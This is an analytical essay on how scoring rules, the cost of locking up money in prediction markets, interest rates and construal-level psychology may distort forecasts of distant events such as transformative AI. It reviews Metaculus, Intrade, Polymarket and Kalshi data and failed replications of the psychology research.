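In October 2016, Metaculus changed its scoring to reward forecasters for being right for as long as possible while a question is open. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) says the change also removed a concern about early resolutions. Each forecast now counts in proportion to how long it stands. If the event happens early, the remaining time scores zero and still counts in the average.

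Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this "score truncation" and explains it with a forecaster named Alex, who sees a 20 percent chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5 percent chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without truncation, Alex's expected score would be 36 for honest forecasts but 68 for forecasting 99 percent on the first day and 5 percent from then on. With truncation, the honest forecasts have the higher expected score, 56 compared with 48.

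This protects honest reporting for someone who updates constantly and does not discount. If she does discount, she still gains by overstating. But truncation gives someone who enters a forecast and leaves it a reason to understate. Suppose she gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening within a year and expects it to come halfway through the year if it happens. She will earn half a year of score if the answer is yes and a full year if it is no. Her best standing forecast is therefore 33 percent, or about 37 percent if she discounts at 33 percent a year. Forecasters in the study made fewer than four forecasts per question on average, so many of them probably had more to gain from low forecasts than from high ones.

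Another rule worked in the same direction. A forecaster's final prediction used to earn a 50 percent bonus, but only if the question closed before it resolved, so forecasters got no bonus when a question resolved yes early. Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after April 2022. Other rewards do not depend on when a question resolves. Metaculus pays tournament prizes after a fixed date and, according to its *Medals FAQ*, awards medals based on rankings over set periods.

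Hoga and Lehmann do not discuss truncation or the bonus. These rules cannot explain why forecasts of unscheduled events were too high, but they do weaken the claim that forecasters were responding to points. Forecasters might instead have been responding to the pleasure of being proved right soon, which the site's scoring formulas do not control. The bonus ended in April 2022, so if forecasters do respond to points, their overestimates of unscheduled events should have grown after that date. Nobody seems to have tested this.

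### Other reasons to overestimate unscheduled events

After their adjustments, Hoga and Lehmann attribute any remaining difference in calibration to time preference. This is justified only if the two types of question don't differ in any other way that affects calibration, but they differ in several such ways.

One is how questions get written. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require public questions to be on notable topics, and recommend quoting public figures' predictions to show why a question matters. People tend to write about a possible invasion or resignation when others are already talking about it, and often the event doesn't happen. Scheduled events such as elections take place regardless of how much attention they get. Forecasters who treat attention as evidence that an event will happen will overestimate the probability of unscheduled events. Weighting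 by topic will not correct this, because the selection happens within each topic.

Forecasters may also neglect base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. A forecaster answering a question about the land bridge to Crimea might follow news from the front without considering how often armies achieve such a breakthrough within a few months. For an election, forecasters can start from past results and polls.

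Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had already found that people on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance of a yes answer. If this bias were equally strong on both types of question, it would cancel out in Hoga and Lehmann's comparison. But a yes on the unscheduled questions always means that something new has happened, so a tendency to expect too much change would affect those questions more.

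Slow updating is a weaker explanation. The chance of an unscheduled event usually falls as the deadline approaches and nothing happens, so a forecaster who updates too slowly will end up with a forecast that is too high. This should affect people's last forecasts more than their first. Hoga and Lehmann found a slope difference of −0.124 when they used only each person's first forecast on each question, and −0.115 when they used only the last. The contrast is clearer in the full lines, where unscheduled events with a first forecast of 30 percent happened 2.9 percentage points less often than scheduled ones with the same forecast. For last forecasts of 30 percent, the difference was 1.0 point. Time preference would produce this pattern because first forecasts involve longer waits, but so would base-rate neglect if news gradually corrects it.

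The unscheduled questions may have been harder, which could partly explain why their calibration line was flatter. If harder questions add random error to forecasts, more of the highest forecasts will be too high by accident, and more of the lowest will be too low. Difficulty would then affect calibration as well as precision. Hoga and Lehmann argue that it affects only precision, because forecasts scatter more widely but still around the right value. Random error cannot be the whole explanation, however. It would make forecasts of 25 percent too low, because they are below the average forecast of 37 percent, but they were too high.

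### Questions asked the other way round

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their data cannot separate time preference from a cognitive bias that affects only unscheduled events. Their main reply relies on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no". Discounting should make forecasts on these questions too low, and on average they were lower than forecasts of equally common scheduled events. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive bias would change direction with the form of the question.

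Some biases would produce this reversal. Suppose people overestimate the chance that a government will fall. They will give too high a number when asked whether it will fall this year and too low a number when asked whether it will survive the year, because their mistake is about the government and not about the word "yes". The reversal counts against a general habit of saying yes, but not against base-rate neglect or an exaggerated expectation of change.

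The sports questions are better evidence on this point because a team's victory is not a continuation of the status quo. Forecasts on these questions were too low, whereas forecasters who overestimate whatever they can vividly imagine should overestimate Germany's chance of winning the World Cup. But the evidence is thin. Hoga and Lehmann describe the pattern as less clear-cut than the one for events that can only happen early. They judged the sample too small and too narrow for their full analysis, since it has only 197 questions, mostly about competitions such as the Super Bowl and Formula 1. Sports forecasters can also consult betting odds, which have no equivalent for most wars or inventions.

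They did add these questions, coded in the opposite direction, to the simpler pooled regression, and the slope difference went from −0.095 to −0.113. The new questions had only 28,667 forecasts, compared with 120,874 on the original unscheduled questions, so the combined figure mostly reflects the original result.

### From four months to several decades

Even if time preference caused the whole gap, the study would not show how large the effect is for a forecast about 2060. Half of the forecasts had a horizon of 118 days or less, and only a handful had one as long as seven years. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the expected wait, as their theorem implies, but they did not estimate how fast. They also warn that their figures are unlikely to be a useful guide to the effect's size elsewhere.

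They had a good reason not to sort forecasts by how long the event took to arrive. Events that arrive within a few weeks mostly came sooner than people expected, so even perfect forecasts would look miscalibrated within that group. The incentive depends on when each forecaster expected the event, which Metaculus does not record.

Sorting forecasts by their horizon would avoid the problem, since everyone knows the deadline in advance. Hoga and Lehmann could have compared one-month, six-month and two-year forecasts, provided every deadline had passed. This would show whether the gap grows at all, though not what happens over 30 years.

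### An experiment to separate incentive from error

No reply or replication seems to have appeared since July 2026. Hoga and Lehmann have published their code, but anyone repeating the analysis must ask Metaculus for the forecasts. More data of the same kind would not establish the cause. Hoga and Lehmann suggest a controlled experiment, which could also measure how steeply forecasters discount.

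Such an experiment would not need to last decades, because the experimenter can separate the date of the event from the date of payment. Suppose a computer will draw a ball next week from an urn that is half red, and participants report the chance of red and are paid according to a proper scoring rule. Everyone sees the draw at the same time. The first group is paid in a year whatever the colour. The second is paid next week if the ball is red and in a year if it is not. The third is paid in a year if the ball is red and next week if it is not. With a discount rate of 33 percent, the groups should report 50, 57 and 43 percent respectively. Any misunderstanding of the urn would affect all three groups alike, so differences between them would have to come from the payment dates.

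A second part could use real unscheduled events with a six-month deadline. The experimenter would randomly assign people to be paid either when the question resolves or always at the deadline. If both groups overestimate the events' probability equally, the cause is an error of judgement or the choice of questions, but if only the group paid on resolution overestimates it, the cause is the incentive. Repeating the urn task, where only the payments need to be delayed, with delays of one, three and five years would show how the incentive grows with the wait.

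## Prices that mix probability with the cost of waiting

Prediction markets reward forecasters with money instead of points. A standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and people trade it until the outcome is clear. If it trades at 40 cents, journalists usually report that the event has a 40 percent chance of happening. Traders who think the event is more likely than that buy the contract. Those who think it is less likely sell, in practice by paying 60 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. The platform holds the two payments, which total $1, until one of the traders collects them.

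Money staked on most prediction markets has traditionally earned no interest before the contract resolves. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who believes that a 50-cent contract has a 60 percent chance of paying out. She expects to gain 10 cents, a 20 percent return, whether it resolves tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, a safe bond at 4 percent would do better, turning her 50 cents into 61. She therefore doesn't buy the contract, although she is sure its price is too low. Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus, who stake no money, do not face this cost.

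### The range in which nobody trades

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this cost affects prices. Let q be the trader's believed probability, p the price, and b the amount that $1 would grow to elsewhere by the time the contract resolves. Buying costs p and pays $1 with probability q, so it is worthwhile only if q is greater than pb. Selling costs 1 − p and pays $1 with probability 1 − q, so it is worthwhile only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)b. Anyone whose belief lies between these limits does nothing:

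1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

If a trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, $1 would grow to about $1.48 over the ten years before a contract resolves, so b is about 1.48. If she believes the event has a 5 percent chance, she will buy only below 0.05/1.48, or 3.4 cents, and sell only above 1 − 0.95/1.48, or 36 cents. A price of 30 cents is six times her probability estimate, but she still won't bet against the event. Even if she were certain that the event would not happen, she would sell only above 32 cents, because at that price she would lock up 68 cents for ten years to collect $1, which is the same 4 percent a year she could earn elsewhere.

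As calculated earlier, the forecaster would pay at most $14.60 for a $100 ticket on the technology with a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2060. At the same 3 percent interest, she would sell only above $78. If the ticket paid as soon as the technology arrived, and she assumed a constant hazard rate, she would pay up to about $26. Her minimum selling price would stay at $78, because a bet against the technology cannot pay out before the deadline.

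The range of beliefs at which people stay out extends further on one side of the price than on the other. If a contract costs 20 cents and b is 1.1, a buyer must believe the chance is above 22 percent, but a seller must believe it is below 12 percent, because she locks up four times as much money per contract. At 80 cents, the buyer needs the larger gap between belief and price. Page and Clemen argue that waiting therefore deters more sellers when the price is low and more buyers when it is high, which pulls the price towards 50 cents.

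In their model, however, the lopsided range alone does not produce this pull. Every trader stakes the same budget, so at 20 cents each seller takes only a quarter as many contracts as each buyer, which offsets the wider range on the selling side. The price rises only if more traders hold beliefs just below it than just above it. This usually happens when beliefs cluster around a single figure, because limited budgets already put the price between the typical belief and 50 percent.

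Suppose traders' beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, so that they average 20 percent and cluster around 12 percent. The model gives a price of about 26.5 cents if the contract resolves at once, and about 35 cents if it resolves in ten years with interest at 4 percent. Fewer than one trader in 20 would take part in the ten-year market. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, a modest cost of waiting would leave the price unchanged at 28.6 cents.

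This bias raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, whereas the incentive to report early dates raises both. If a technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving, the two distortions each make it look too likely. If it has a 90 percent chance, an impatient forecaster will report more than 90 percent, but the market price will tend to be below 90 cents.

### The bias on Intrade

Page and Clemen looked for the bias in 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. The markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most. Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3 percent of the time, and those that traded at 80 cents paid out 87.4 percent. In political markets the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent, while prices on other subjects were only slightly biased.

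The bias was larger when more time remained. On Page and Clemen's fitted curve, a 20-cent contract had about an 18 percent chance of paying out if it was about to resolve, and about a 15 percent chance if it had 100 days left. With a full year left, the chance could be anywhere from 2 to 13 percent, because their published coefficient is so heavily rounded. The curve also can't be extended to longer waits. When Maresca applied it to events two years away with true probabilities of 5 and 95 percent, it gave implausible errors of more than 30 percentage points.

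Page and Clemen used the later half of their Intrade data to test a strategy of buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. It returned 9.55 percent on average, and traders would have needed a discount rate of about 25 percent a year to find it unattractive. The cost of waiting could therefore explain the whole bias only if traders were very impatient. Page and Clemen suggest that gamblers may want to keep their money free for more bets, so waiting could cost them more than bank interest implies. But Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and the bias persisted.

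The model also fails for very high and very low prices. If savings accounts pay 5 percent, nobody who cares only about profit should trade above 95 cents or below 5 cents with a year left. People did trade at such prices, which were fairly accurate. Some of these traders may have enjoyed the bet or wanted to influence the published price.

Horse-racing bettors also overpay for outsiders and underpay for favourites, even though their money is tied up only briefly. Researchers have attributed this pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, to bettors misjudging small probabilities and to their liking for bets with a small chance of a large prize. The bias on Intrade is therefore evidence for the cost of waiting only if it is larger for contracts that take longer to settle.

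Mispricing does not always grow with the length of a market. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding, in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*, studied 3,363 political markets on the exchange PredictIt from 2014 to 2016. On their measure, which adds up the gaps between prices and outcome frequencies, the average bias was 0.038 in markets that lasted up to ten days and 0.008 in those that lasted more than 50. On the last day of trading, however, the bias was larger in the long markets, at 0.151 compared with 0.058 in the short ones. Waiting cannot explain a large bias on the last day, when it costs almost nothing. Restocchi and colleagues suspect that media coverage draws in late bettors who follow the crowd. Their daily figures go back only about 50 days before the end of a market, and locking up money for 50 days at 4 percent a year costs only about half a percent. The study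 therefore offers little evidence about contracts that take years to resolve.

### How much of the error is a discount?

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, have since produced far more data. For months, Polymarket contracts that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents. Taken as a probability, that price implies a 4 percent chance that he would return. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2 percent but would have to lock up her money for most of the year.

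They treat a price as the believed probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. To estimate the discount, they took markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and did not later reverse sharply. For each length of wait, they assumed that the highest prices were for outcomes traders considered practically certain, so any shortfall from $1 was the cost of waiting. They then divided the other prices by this discount.

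Before the adjustment for discounting, buyers of contracts priced at 90 cents or more gained 1.7 cents more per contract for every additional 100 days of waiting. Gebele and Matthes tried three discounts, which averaged 3.1, 4.4 and 6.9 percent a year, depending on which of the highest prices they used. Adjusting for these cut the 1.7 cents to between 0.9 and 0.2 cents, so by this measure discounting explains 48 to 88 percent of the apparent increase in error with time. The lower end of that range is safer, because any remaining doubt about the "certain" contracts makes the estimated discount too large.

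Among contracts with more than 180 days left, the adjustment reduced miscalibration by 20 percent. It improved their Brier score, which measures overall accuracy, by only 0.6 percent, because most of that score came from real uncertainty about the outcome.

A discount of this size would matter more over a decade. At 4.4 percent a year, a contract that pays $1 in ten years for an event certain to happen would cost 65 cents, so the opposite contract would cost 35 cents even though it could never pay out. There is no market evidence yet on whether such rates hold over ten years.

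Polymarket has a feature that reduces how much money traders must lock up. Suppose eight candidates are running for an office and a trader bets against seven of them. At most one of the seven can win, so she will collect at least $6. Polymarket lets her exchange the seven contracts for $6 now and a contract on the eighth candidate. Only the last $1 of her possible payout is then delayed, so a discount of 4 cents on the dollar comes to about 0.6 cents for each of her seven original contracts. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in markets with this feature than in others, and generally closer still when there were more possible winners. This is better evidence for the cost of waiting than a comparison between platforms, because it comes from a single exchange.

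But letting traders share collateral across outcomes does not reduce losses on unlikely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost an average of 19 cents per dollar spent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an average loss of zero. The losses were no smaller in markets with shared collateral, but they should have been if locked-up money were a simple explanation for the bias. The estimate also depends heavily on how markets are weighted. These buyers lost 6.3 percent if each market counts equally, but gained 4.1 percent if related markets are grouped and each group counts equally.

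The two findings may be compatible. Gebele and Matthes measured how close to $1 a practically certain contract can trade at each length of wait. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's main figures average all cheap purchases, over long and short waits. The cost of waiting could limit the price of practically certain outcomes, while misjudgement or a taste for gambling causes most of the losses on unlikely ones.

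### The subject matters as well as the wait

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and length of wait, Le estimated a slope, the number by which the logarithm of a price's odds must be multiplied to match what happened. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The table gives Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last column converts a 70-cent price into a probability using the slope alone, which ignores any general tendency for prices to be too high or too low.

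| Subject | Slope, one to two days left | Slope, over a month left | Chance implied by 70 cents, over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% |

Prices were closer to 50 cents at the longer wait in all six subjects, although entertainment prices remained slightly too extreme. Discounting could contribute to the shift toward 50 cents, but it cannot explain the differences between subjects. Political prices were already too close to 50 cents with two days to a week left, when a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83 percent. Even at a discount rate of 25 percent a year, waiting a week costs less than half a percent. Le suggests that committed supporters on opposite sides may bet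 against each other and keep the price near 50 cents.

Using the slope for politics or finance to correct a ten-year contract on advanced AI would be guesswork. Le's categories for Kalshi do not include technology, and the longest time category combines every contract with more than a month left.

### Paying traders to wait

One remedy is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, though only for selected long-running markets. In early 2026 the rates were 3.25 percent on Kalshi and 4 percent on Polymarket. Near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as the theory predicts, but the exchanges also differ in users, fees and rules. Gebele and Matthes found no clear change in Polymarket's implied discount after it introduced interest.

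Too few long contracts have resolved since then for a direct test, so Maresca ran a simulation. Each of 400 markets had ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2. The event had a true probability of either 5 or 95 percent, and each trader saw 200 random draws that were good but imperfect evidence of which. The traders could also put money into a safe asset paying 4 percent a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10 percent. The instructions gave the time to resolution as either four days or two years. Traders had equally good information in both cases, so differences between the cases could not arise from distant events being harder to predict.

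| | Average pricing error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83 percent of the increase. An economic model that Maresca adapted to the experiment had predicted an increase of about 6 points. The effect on participation was much larger, and Maresca argues that it may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

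The small error is encouraging, but the simulated traders never had to wait or go without their money. Maresca also left out cautious traders, who had rarely entered the market in trial runs. And two years is short compared with the horizons of many technology forecasts.

A trader who earns interest at the rate of a savings account still gives up the higher return she might expect elsewhere. If she expects 10 percent a year from shares and her contract pays 4 percent, she loses 6 percentage points a year. The exchanges also calculate interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

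Paying interest on some markets may worsen prices in others. A trader who holds both sides of a contract is certain to collect $1, so in a market that pays interest she can earn 4 percent with little risk. Gebele and Matthes warn that she may then demand a higher return before locking up money in markets that pay no interest, although they have not yet seen this clearly in the data.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

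Long-term bond prices may also reflect beliefs about AI. An inflation-linked government bond repays a fixed amount of purchasing power on a set date, and the return lenders demand depends partly on what they expect life to be like by then. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these returns can show whether investors expect transformative AI, defined as either AI that raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or AI with aims contrary to ours that causes human extinction.

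People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in 20 years also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Fear of extinction could affect bond prices by changing what people do with their money beforehand, even though a bet on extinction could never pay out.

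The simplest version of the argument uses an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate of time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives an interest rate of 2 percent, close to the level in rich countries when they wrote, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra time preference, so a 1 percent risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

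Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the low real rates of May 2023, 1.2 percent over one year and 1.6 percent over 30 years, as evidence for the first possibility. In this theory, the one-year rate depends on growth over the next year, so it is nearly irrelevant to a forecast for 2043. The 30-year rate is relevant but does not translate directly into a probability.

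To see why, suppose transformative AI has a probability P of arriving within T years. Suppose also that, if it arrives, a bond's repayment at the end of that time will be worth almost nothing to the lender, because she will be either enormously rich or dead. She then values the bond only for the cases in which AI does not arrive. If r₀ is the interest rate she would demand without any prospect of AI, then

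e^(−rT) = (1 − P) × e^(−r₀T), so P = 1 − e^(−(r − r₀)T)

Nobody can observe r₀. If the 30-year rate is 1.6 percent, the implied probability of transformative AI is zero when r₀ is 1.6 percent, 14 percent when r₀ is 1.1 percent, and 26 percent when r₀ is 0.6 percent. By the Ramsey rule, r₀ includes the rate of time preference, so someone who assumes more patient investors will infer a higher chance of AI from the same bond. Economists cannot measure time preference to within half a percentage point, and an error of that size changes the implied probability in these examples by 12 to 14 percentage points.

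Under the formula, an even chance of transformative AI within 30 years would raise the 30-year rate by only 2.3 points, not to 31 percent. This is the largest rise the argument allows for that probability, because a repayment cannot be worth less than zero. Tracking changes in the rate over time would avoid the need to know r₀, but only if r₀ stayed constant, and a change in government borrowing could move it.

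Chow and colleagues have evidence that real interest rates and growth are related. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. In surveys of professional forecasters, from a dataset covering 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher real rates. But these data concern ordinary variation in growth. In the survey analysis, they dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, whereas their AI scenario involves a change of 29 percentage points.

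### Would AI make money less valuable?

The argument depends on people valuing an extra dollar less after AI arrives, and Chow and colleagues list cases in which they might not. If people care only about having more than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally will not make an extra dollar less valuable to them. If AI brings a stream of desirable new goods, even very rich people may want more money. In both cases the prospect of fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not a single thing.

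Uncertainty can even lower rates, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. In one version of the equation, Chow and colleagues subtract a term for the variance of growth:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

With σ at 1, a rise in the standard deviation of growth from zero to about 28 percentage points would cancel the effect of a four-point rise in expected growth on the interest rate. A worker who thinks AI will either make her rich or take away her income may therefore want to save more, even if she expects the economy as a whole to boom.

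Caleb Maresca, the economist who ran the simulated markets, has built two models of how people might save before AI arrives, with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because those with more wealth at that point receive a larger share of its labour. Expectations of AI can push interest rates up well before any breakthrough, and if growth then reaches 30 percent, rates settle at about 35 percent.

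The second model accounts for differences between households and for investment risk. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if AI spreads quickly. If this model is closer to the truth, investors in 2023 could have expected transformative AI within 30 years and still accepted a real return of 1.6 percent.

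## Whether distant events seem less likely because they are distant

Distance in time might change what a forecaster believes, unlike incentives or the cost of waiting. A technology that could arrive in 2060 may seem less real to her than one that could arrive next year, and she might take that feeling as a sign that it is less likely.

The best-known psychological basis for this idea is construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to develop in 1998. People can think about the same thing concretely or abstractly. For example, they can think of locking a door as putting a key in a lock or as making the house secure. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things remote from their direct experience, such as events in the far future, in distant places or in the lives of strangers.

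Wakslak, Trope and colleagues argued in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (2006) that improbability is a kind of distance. An almost certain event is nearly part of a person's experience, while an unlikely one is only hypothetical, and people do speak of a "remote possibility". In one of their seven experiments, 95 students imagined plans such as a camping trip, then sorted related objects into groups. Some read that there was a 95 percent chance of sun, so the trip would almost certainly go ahead, and others that there was a 95 percent chance of rain. Students who thought the plans were unlikely to go ahead used fewer and broader groups, which the researchers took as a sign of more abstract thinking.

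People may think about remote things in outline out of habit. They learn to do so because they usually know less about remote things than near ones, and they may continue even when they know just as much about both.

In that experiment, a change in probability affected how people thought. A bias in forecasting would require the reverse effect, in which distance in time makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking changes the probabilities they give.

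### From abstract thinking to lower probabilities

Cheryl Wakslak and Trope tested the second of these steps in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009). In several studies, they led some participants to think abstractly and others to think concretely. The abstract group gave lower probabilities, even when the task used to make them think abstractly was unrelated to the events they were judging.

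A 2015 paper by Eva Lermer, Bernhard Streicher and colleagues, whose abstract appears in barfblog's *Estimating risk*, likewise found that thinking concretely makes risks seem more likely. Its participants included lay people and professional risk managers. Thinking concretely seemed to help the managers estimate how likely common events were, but thinking abstractly did not help them with extremely unlikely events. The experiments in both papers manipulated how people thought, not how far away the events were.

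If distance makes people think abstractly, and abstract thinking lowers probability estimates, then all distant events should seem less likely. Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, drew a different prediction from the same theory. If improbability is a kind of distance, people should associate unlikely events with distant settings and likely events with near ones. Distance should then raise the estimated probability of unlikely events and lower that of likely ones. Wakslak tested this in five experiments, mostly with students.

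| What participants judged | Near and distant settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which friend's cat has a common blood protein and which has a rare one | 3 miles or 3,000 miles away | 71% gave the rare protein to the distant cat |
| When a poker player got one pair and when he got four of a kind | Rounds 1 to 10 of one evening | Average guesses were round 3.5 for the pair and 5.2 for four of a kind |
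| How to divide $100 in bets on a boxing match with a strong favourite | 3 miles or 3,000 miles away | $10 on the underdog if near, $17 if distant |
| How likely a tenant was to suffer something that insurance covers | One day or one year ahead | Distance raised low estimates and lowered high ones |
| Whether a gambler would draw an ace | A casino on the same coast or the opposite one | Expectation of an ace was 3.1 out of 9 if near, 3.8 if distant |

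Only the poker and insurance experiments varied time, and neither is strong evidence of a bias. In the poker game, four of a kind was equally likely in every round, so the average guess should have been round 5.5, which is close to what participants said. They guessed an earlier round for a pair. But a player has a 42 percent chance of getting a pair in each round and will probably get several in an evening. If participants were thinking of the player's first pair, an early guess was sensible, because that pair would come in round 2.3 on average.

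In the insurance experiment, participants read about a man who would be renting a house either in a day or in a year. Some were told that a surprisingly large percentage of people who buy renters' insurance collect money on it, and others that a very small percentage do. Those told "large" put his chance of a mishap at 59 percent if he was renting the next day and 42 percent if he was renting in a year. Those told "very small" put it at 15 percent for the next day and 29 percent for a year later.

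The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant by itself. Each of the four groups had only about 13 people, so the true effect of the delay on the higher estimates could be anything from a fall of 35 points to a slight rise. The pattern could also reflect sound reasoning. The percentage of people who collect today is weaker evidence about next year than about tomorrow, so a good forecaster would rely on it less when estimating next year's figure, which would move her estimate towards the middle from either side.

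The card experiment avoids this problem, since the odds of drawing an ace are the same on both coasts. But it varied place rather than time, and participants rated their expectation and surprise on nine-point scales instead of estimating probabilities.

Delay may also change how people use a probability they already have. Michael Sagristano, Trope and Liberman reported in 2002 that when people chose between gambles, those who expected to play later gave more weight to the size of the prize and less to the chance of winning it. Wakslak and colleagues cite this as an example of a general tendency to focus on ends over means when an event is far off. But the finding is about choice, and people can neglect a probability without misjudging it. A government might plan too eagerly for a spectacular technology in 2060 even if its forecasters had estimated the technology's probability correctly.

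### How the theory has fared

Hundreds of experiments seemed to support construal level theory. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 125 studies of whether distance makes people think more abstractly. The near and distant groups differed by an average of 0.475 standard deviations, about the usual size in social psychology. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, probably because nobody had published them. A standard correction, which fills in the missing studies by assuming the results should be symmetrical, reduced the estimate to 0.299.

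More recent work gives the theory much less support. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. One repeated the original 1998 study of time, in which 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. The two groups' choices differed by 0.92 standard deviations in 1998 but by 0.08 in the replication, where people imagining next year chose 9.4 abstract descriptions on average and people imagining tomorrow chose 9.1.

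Another of the four experiments varied likelihood. Participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance. The difference between the two conditions was 0.03 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with no effect. Calderon had led an earlier attempt, in 2020, to replicate part of the 2006 work on improbability, and it also failed.

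A study would need almost 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the earlier studies typically had about 70. If 0.08 is the true size of the effect, most of their positive results must have come from chance, flexible analysis or selective publication.

A broader check gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that the 1998 study was just an unlucky choice. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference on improving psychological research, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations.

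Statistical reanalyses of the older literature are less decisive. Calderon and colleagues cite one by Maier and others, which corrected the 2015 data for publication bias and estimated the effect to be near zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method behind such estimates can pull real effects towards zero, so a low estimate does not prove that there is no effect. Yet the same blog's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) argues that readers should accept only results with a p-value below 0.001 in this literature, a much stricter threshold than usual, to keep the risk of false positives low.

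Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 78-laboratory project. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new replication, which both found an effect of time.

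Some of these objections have limited force. When Calderon and colleagues excluded the fifth of participants who could not recall which time they had been asked to imagine, the estimate stayed at 0.08. They also found no sign that the effect varied by country or language. But abstract descriptions tended to sound more positive than concrete ones, and adjusting for this raised the estimate for time to 0.12. These results make a small effect of time on abstraction plausible, but not a large one.

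Distance is supposed to affect probability judgements by making people think more abstractly. When researchers directly asked people to think abstractly or concretely, scores on the activity questionnaire differed by 1.42 standard deviations between the two instructions. A one-year delay changed scores by 0.08 standard deviations, about 6 percent as much. Suppose, for illustration, that direct instructions to think abstractly lowered a forecaster's probability by 10 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a one-year delay would lower it by about 0.6 points.

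None of the large replications measured probability estimates directly. Wakslak's findings could hold even if abstraction doesn't explain them, because people might simply associate "unlikely" with "far away". But the experiments were small and come from a literature that has replicated badly, so they deserve little weight until somebody repeats them with many more participants.

### A forecast decades ahead

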